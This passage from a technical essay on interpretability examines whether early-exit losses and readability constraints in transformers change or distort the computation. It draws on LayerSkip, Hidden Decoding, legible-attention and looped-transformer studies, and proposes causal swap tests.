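These findings have two main interpretations. In the first, each layer refines a single prediction that runs through the whole stack. This explains why deleting one layer usually does little harm, why easy tokens appear early and why the tuned lens can follow a prediction as it develops. The simplest version, in which layers refine the prediction in the output head's format, also implies that direct readings should improve during training, but they got worse in SmolLM3 and OLMo3.

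On the other account, middle layers use specialised formats that suit the layers above them, so better training can improve the final prediction while making direct readings of the middle layers worse. This would explain why SimLens could extract answers from middle layers that were unreadable to the output head. It explains less well why models still work after layers are deleted or swapped, because a layer that depended on a format only its neighbour could produce should fail without that neighbour. The account can hold only if the formats change gradually or many layers read the same parts of the stream.

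The accounts are compatible if layers refine a prediction in a format that the output head decodes poorly, and the last few layers convert it to one the head decodes well. The large angles that Gu and colleagues measured close to the output fit this explanation. But format cannot explain everything. In Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the middle layers had narrowed the prediction to the set of possible answers but apparently had not selected one, so a better way of decoding those layers would not have found the answer.

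Training a new tuned lens at each checkpoint would help separate the two effects. If the tuned lens's readings stayed equally close to the final prediction while the logit lens got worse, the middle layers would mainly have changed format. If the tuned lens's readings also moved away from the final prediction, the model would probably be doing more of the computation in later layers, although the format could also have become too dependent on context for an affine map to decode.

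## Whether forced readability changes or distorts the computation

A middle layer can learn to predict the next token well without revealing more about how the model works. The early-exit loss may have changed the computation, so that the model reaches its answers differently from one trained without that loss. It may also have added a prediction that the output head can decode but later layers do not use. Perplexity and accuracy cannot show whether either has happened, because they measure only the predictions.

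### Interference between early and late predictions

The layers below an exit have to complete a prediction there and also prepare features for the layers above. Let $\theta$ be the weights that both predictions depend on. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the exit loss alone changes the final loss by about

$$-\eta\;\nabla_\theta C(h_l)\cdot\nabla_\theta C(h_L)$$

The exit loss helps the final prediction when its gradient points in a similar direction to that of the final loss, and harms it when the two point in opposite directions. Image researchers had seen this harm by 2018, when Gao Huang and others reported in their work on Multi-Scale DenseNets that early classifiers could make later ones less accurate.

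Interference can sometimes be avoided. In the toy model with the quarter-turn, the middle vector is (0, 3) for "yes" and (−3, 0) for "no". For a middle vector $(x, y)$, the exit's prediction depends only on $x - y$, while the last layer's turn makes the final prediction depend only on $x + y$. Moving the "yes" vector to (3, 0) satisfies both losses without changing the last layer, and both predictions then give the right answer a 95% probability in either case. A real stream has thousands of dimensions but also much more to carry, and the layers below an exit can do only a limited amount of computation. This may be why the drop in performance varies so much, from almost none in some LayerSkip models to several points on exam questions in others, where the change of training data may also have contributed.

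### Supervising every stream in Hidden Decoding

*Hidden Decoding at Scale* (WeChat AI, 2026) provides a controlled comparison. It describes a model that gives each token more computation by including it $n$ times in the input, with a separate embedding table for each copy. With two copies, "the cat sat" becomes the₁ the₂ cat₁ cat₂ sat₁ sat₂. The first copies form one stream and the second copies form another. Attention lets a token's second copy use what the model computed at its first copy.

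These streams are extra positions in the text, not layers. Each copy passes through the whole stack and has its own vector at every layer. A loss on an earlier stream therefore applies to the last layer's output at an extra position, whereas an exit loss applies to an intermediate layer's output.

The standard method applies the next-token loss only to the last stream. WeChat AI compared it with two alternatives on a mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion parameters:

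| Version | Loss | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream, as in an ordinary model | 1.908 | 53.4 | 68.7 |
| Two streams, both supervised | 1.880 | 55.5 | 65.8 |
| Two streams, outputs added before the prediction | 1.877 | 55.6 | 71.9 |
| Two streams, only the last supervised | 1.874 | 56.5 | 74.3 |

Supervising both streams keeps about four fifths of the improvement in loss from adding a second stream. The remaining difference in loss is 0.006, or about 0.6% in perplexity, and could be chance variation between runs. The drop on ARC-Challenge is larger and puts the model below the version with one stream, although scores on such tests are noisy. If the decline is real, the first copy may do better preparatory work when it isn't also trained to predict, or the final stream may have received a smaller share of the training signal.

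The earlier streams do not become readable by themselves. WeChat AI applied the output head to each stream in an eight-stream version of Qwen3-8B. The top token of an intermediate stream differed from the final stream's in up to 63% of cases. The intermediate predictions were also less certain. Several streams had an entropy above 3 bits, compared with 2.09 bits in the last. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* interprets the higher entropy as a broader set of candidates from which the final stream selects.

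The readings are not enough to support that interpretation. The head decoded each earlier stream's vector after the last layer, but nothing in the model uses that vector, because the final stream attends to keys and values computed from the inputs to each layer. There is better evidence that the earlier streams matter. WeChat AI trained 21-billion-parameter models whose streams shared one set of keys and values in most layers, and their average scores were about 0.8 points lower in both layouts tested. The earlier streams evidently supply something useful, but the readings do not show what it is.

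### Readable parts without useful content

A model can also satisfy a readability constraint with a component that carries almost no information. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) tried to make attention heads readable. An attention head, one of several in a layer's attention step, computes a value vector for each token, averages these vectors according to its attention weights and writes the result to the residual stream through an output projection. Oskin tied what the head writes to the token embeddings, so that every contribution would decode into words. The head then collapsed to writing the same output for every input, a guess based on how common each word is.

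The gradient shows why such a guess is tempting. Suppose a unit can only add a fixed score $b_v$ for each token $v$. Averaged over the training text, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial b_v} = \bar p_v - f_v$$

where $\bar p_v$ is the average probability the model gives to $v$ and $f_v$ is how often $v$ occurs. If four tokens make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of a text, a uniform guess has a loss of 1.39 and a guess that matches these frequencies has 1.21. The unit gets this gain without using the context. Once the averages match, only context can lower the loss further. Oskin's explanation is that a constant was the cheapest way to lower the loss, which accounts for the start of the collapse better than for its persistence. Perhaps other parts of the model had by then learned to use the context.

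An exit loss is harder to satisfy with a constant guess based on word frequencies, because it scores the complete prediction. The LayerSkip version of Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of about 8 at its middle layer, far lower than word frequencies alone could achieve. In the earliest layers, though, a guess close to those frequencies may be nearly the best available, so an early exit should at least beat the frequency guess before anyone interprets its predictions.

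Oskin then constrained the value vector instead and left the output projection free. Each entry passes through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so it can act as a detector for some feature of the token. In a second design, which Oskin calls Boolean, each entry combines two detectors to represent either "A and B" or "A and not B". Training adds a sparsity penalty that pushes the detectors towards 0, a crispness penalty that pushes them towards the nearer of 0 and 1, or both.

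Oskin tested this on 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. An entry counted as selective if it varied with the context and was close to 0 or 1 for most tokens. With half the heads Boolean and only the sparsity penalty, 60% of the Boolean heads' entries were selective and 32% were constant. Adding the crispness penalty lowered the selective share to 38% and raised the constant share to 58%. The model with mostly constant entries still scored 24.8% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, close to the ordinary model's 25.4%. These are single training runs, but they show that normal performance does not guarantee that the readable parts carry any information.

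A later paper, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), explains the failure of the crispness penalty, which is the average of $v(1-v)$ for an entry $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $v$. A perfect detector that is 1 for half of all tokens and 0 for the rest has $\mu = 0.5$ and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. The problem is that a dead unit, which is always 0, also has a penalty of zero and is easier to reach. Oskin calls the penalty a variance-minimiser, which is misleading because, at a fixed average, more variance lowers the penalty.

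The remedy was a further penalty on any entry whose variance falls below 0.003. In the resulting model, 78% of units in the feed-forward part and 50% in the attention values were selective. But Oskin also uses 0.003 as the threshold for counting a unit as selective, so these percentages partly measure how well the model met the new penalty. A unit that is 1 for one token in 330 and 0 otherwise would count as selective even if those tokens had nothing in common.

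In the same paper, Oskin penalised units for being active together, and this readability penalty reorganised the model. A concept that had involved 562 units came to occupy one, with no measured loss of quality. Explaining a single prediction took about 15 components, compared with roughly 1,200 in an ordinary model. The new model is therefore easier to study and edit, but its explanations don't describe the ordinary model. Oskin notes that the lost shared structure might matter for unfamiliar combinations of concepts, which the paper did not test.

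### After the intermediate supervision ends

If readable intermediate states disappear as soon as training stops rewarding them, they probably contribute little to the final prediction. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, tested this on a task whose intermediate answers are known. Each problem lists who passes an object to whom, then gives a starting person and a number of steps. For example, if Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai, three steps from Ben lead to Kai.

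Shapiro ran the middle 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers repeatedly, once for each step. At first, the state after every loop was scored during training, so in the example the states had to decode as Max, Eve and Kai. Each state was decoded the same way as the final answer, through the model's last six layers and output head, so this is a weaker requirement than direct readability. During the last 1,000 training steps, only the final answer was scored.

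The model still worked step by step. On new problems with one to four steps, 625 of 640 states decoded as the correct person. When Shapiro ran extra loops, 357 of 384 states moved on to the next correct person in the chain, and only one repeated the answer. A second version, which kept the original weights frozen and trained about 6 million added parameters, did better, with 636 of 640 states correct and 380 of 384 extra loops continuing the chain.

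The final phase was not a neutral test, however, because every loop uses the same weights. The number of steps in a problem also determines which loop produces the final answer, so a two-step problem is answered after the second loop. If the final phase mixed problems of different lengths, as the test did, it still graded each of the first few loops on some problems. The test's counts are consistent with 64 problems of each length, in which case 256 of the 640 states were final answers. Even if all 15 errors were among the other 384, 96% of the intermediate states would be correct. But a middle layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights and never produces the final answer, so nothing comparable would protect its readability.

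A thousand steps is also a short training run, and a model that already answers nearly everything correctly is under little pressure to change. The procedure was much less stable when the training task changed. Shapiro taught the second version to follow the chain in reverse, with some of the old problems mixed in. Within 100 steps, accuracy on the worst group of forward problems fell to 9%.

### From a reading to a causal claim

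Suppose the output head decodes "Cairo" at layer 20 of a language model. The claim that the model uses "Cairo" at that layer requires several premises:

1. The reading depends on the input and is not a constant guess.
2. The information is in the vector, and the reader did not compute it.
3. Later layers respond to the part of the vector that the head decodes.
4. They respond to it as "Cairo", so that replacing it with "Paris" would lead to what the model normally does with "Paris", and not just to confusion.

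Trying different prompts can show whether the reading depends on the input. A simple reader such as the logit lens can compute little of the answer itself. But even an accurate reading at layer 20 cannot show what later layers do with the vector.

An exit loss makes it harder to show that later layers use a prediction, because it trains the prediction to be decodable whether or not they use it. Suppose that in ordinary models the head can decode a prediction in 60% of the cases where later layers use it and in 20% of the cases where they don't. Successful decoding then triples the estimated odds that later layers use the prediction. If an exit loss raises both figures to 95%, successful decoding leaves those odds unchanged.

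In the toy model, the exit can mislead an experimenter who edits the "yes" vector after the exit loss has moved it to (3, 0). Changing the vector to (0, 3) reverses the sign of $x - y$ but keeps $x + y$ the same, so the exit now gives "no" a probability of 95%, while the final prediction is still "yes" at 95%. Changing (3, 0) to (0, −3) instead keeps $x - y$ the same and reverses the sign of $x + y$, so the exit still predicts "yes" but the final answer becomes "no".

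In a real transformer, an intervention has a further complication. If an experimenter adds a vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer $l$, and primes mark the values after the change, the final vector changes by

$$h'_L - h_L = \delta + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1}\big[f_j(h'_j) - f_j(h_j)\big]$$

The first term reaches the output head through the residual connection even if no later layer responds, so only the sum shows what the later layers did. When the toy vector changes from (3, 0) to (0, 3), $\delta$ lowers the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 6, and the last layer's response raises it by 6. The last layer responds to the readable part of the vector only by cancelling it. An experiment should therefore measure the direct effect and the response of later layers separately.

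The SimLens experiments showed that information can also be useful without being readable. Oskin cites Nadaf's work on function vectors as another example. Adding these vectors to a model's stream makes it perform a task, but they do not decode into sensible tokens. In Oskin's own model, most feed-forward units detected something specific, but only about half wrote something to the stream that decoded into a recognisable category of words.

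### Swapping states in looped transformers

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) combines readings with interventions in small looped transformers. In the main task, the model receives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow in order. The training loss is computed only on the final entity, so it doesn't require the intermediate entities to be readable.

In one of the two kinds of model that Liang and colleagues studied, the logit lens finds each intermediate entity at the position of its relation in the list. To test whether the model uses these entities, they replaced a state with one from a run that had the same relations but a different starting entity. If the model uses the state, the rest of the chain should continue from the new entity. They tried this on 64 problems with 14 steps, three more than the longest in training. After a swap at the fifth position,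 the sixth entity followed the new chain in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer did so in 73.4%.

But after the model had processed a state for several more loops, later computation could hardly use it, even though the logit lens still decoded the correct entity 96.9% of the time. The score for the next entity in the chain fell from 0.650 with a fresh state to 0.038 with an old one. Liang and colleagues found a direction in the stream that accounts for the difference. Adding it to an old state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a fresh state lowered the score to 0.031.

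In the other kind of model, a similar direction determines whether a relation is ready for use. Replacing a relation's state with a later one lowered the accuracy of the corresponding step from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding the direction fully restored accuracy. Adding a random direction of the same length had no effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the recovery.

These results come from three-layer models trained on artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often large language models hold readable but unusable information. They do show that a model can hold such information even when it is trained without an exit loss.

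Liang and colleagues also found models that answered correctly although many of the expected intermediate values were hard to decode. One of their tasks repeatedly multiplies a number by a given factor, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by a fixed number. With a factor of 10 and division by 50, both 3 and 8 lead to 31, so a model that has to report only the result doesn't need to distinguish them. An exit loss on every intermediate value would force it to do so. The decoded values would then match the textbook procedure, but partly because the exit loss had removed a shortcut the model would otherwise have taken.

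### A test on the LayerSkip models

Researchers could run the same kind of test on the public LayerSkip models. Take the prompts "The capital of Egypt is" and "The capital of France is", and let $d$ be the direction, with length 1, that most directly shifts the output head's preference from "Paris" to "Cairo". For a middle vector $h$ from the first prompt and $h^*$ from the second, the swap is

$$h' = h + d\,\big(d\cdot(h^* - h)\big)$$

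This replaces only the part of the vector that determines the head's choice between the two answers. The experimenter then runs the remaining layers and measures how much of the change in the final scores comes from how those layers respond to the swap. Two other swaps would serve as controls. One would make a change of the same length along a random direction, and the other would replace everything in the vector except the part along $d$.

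The comparison needs three models: the original Llama, its LayerSkip version and a version trained on the same additional text without layer dropout or exit losses. If later layers respond more strongly and specifically to the readable part in the LayerSkip version than in the third model, LayerSkip training has made the readings a better guide to what the model uses. If the readings are much better but the response is no stronger, the exit loss has mainly added a prediction that the later layers do not need.

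To test for distortion, the experimenter can also disable each attention head and feed-forward step in turn and record which ones the final answer depends on. If the LayerSkip version and the third model depend on the same parts, findings from the LayerSkip version probably carry over to ordinary models. If not, the LayerSkip version is a poor substitute for an ordinary Llama, even though it is easier to read.
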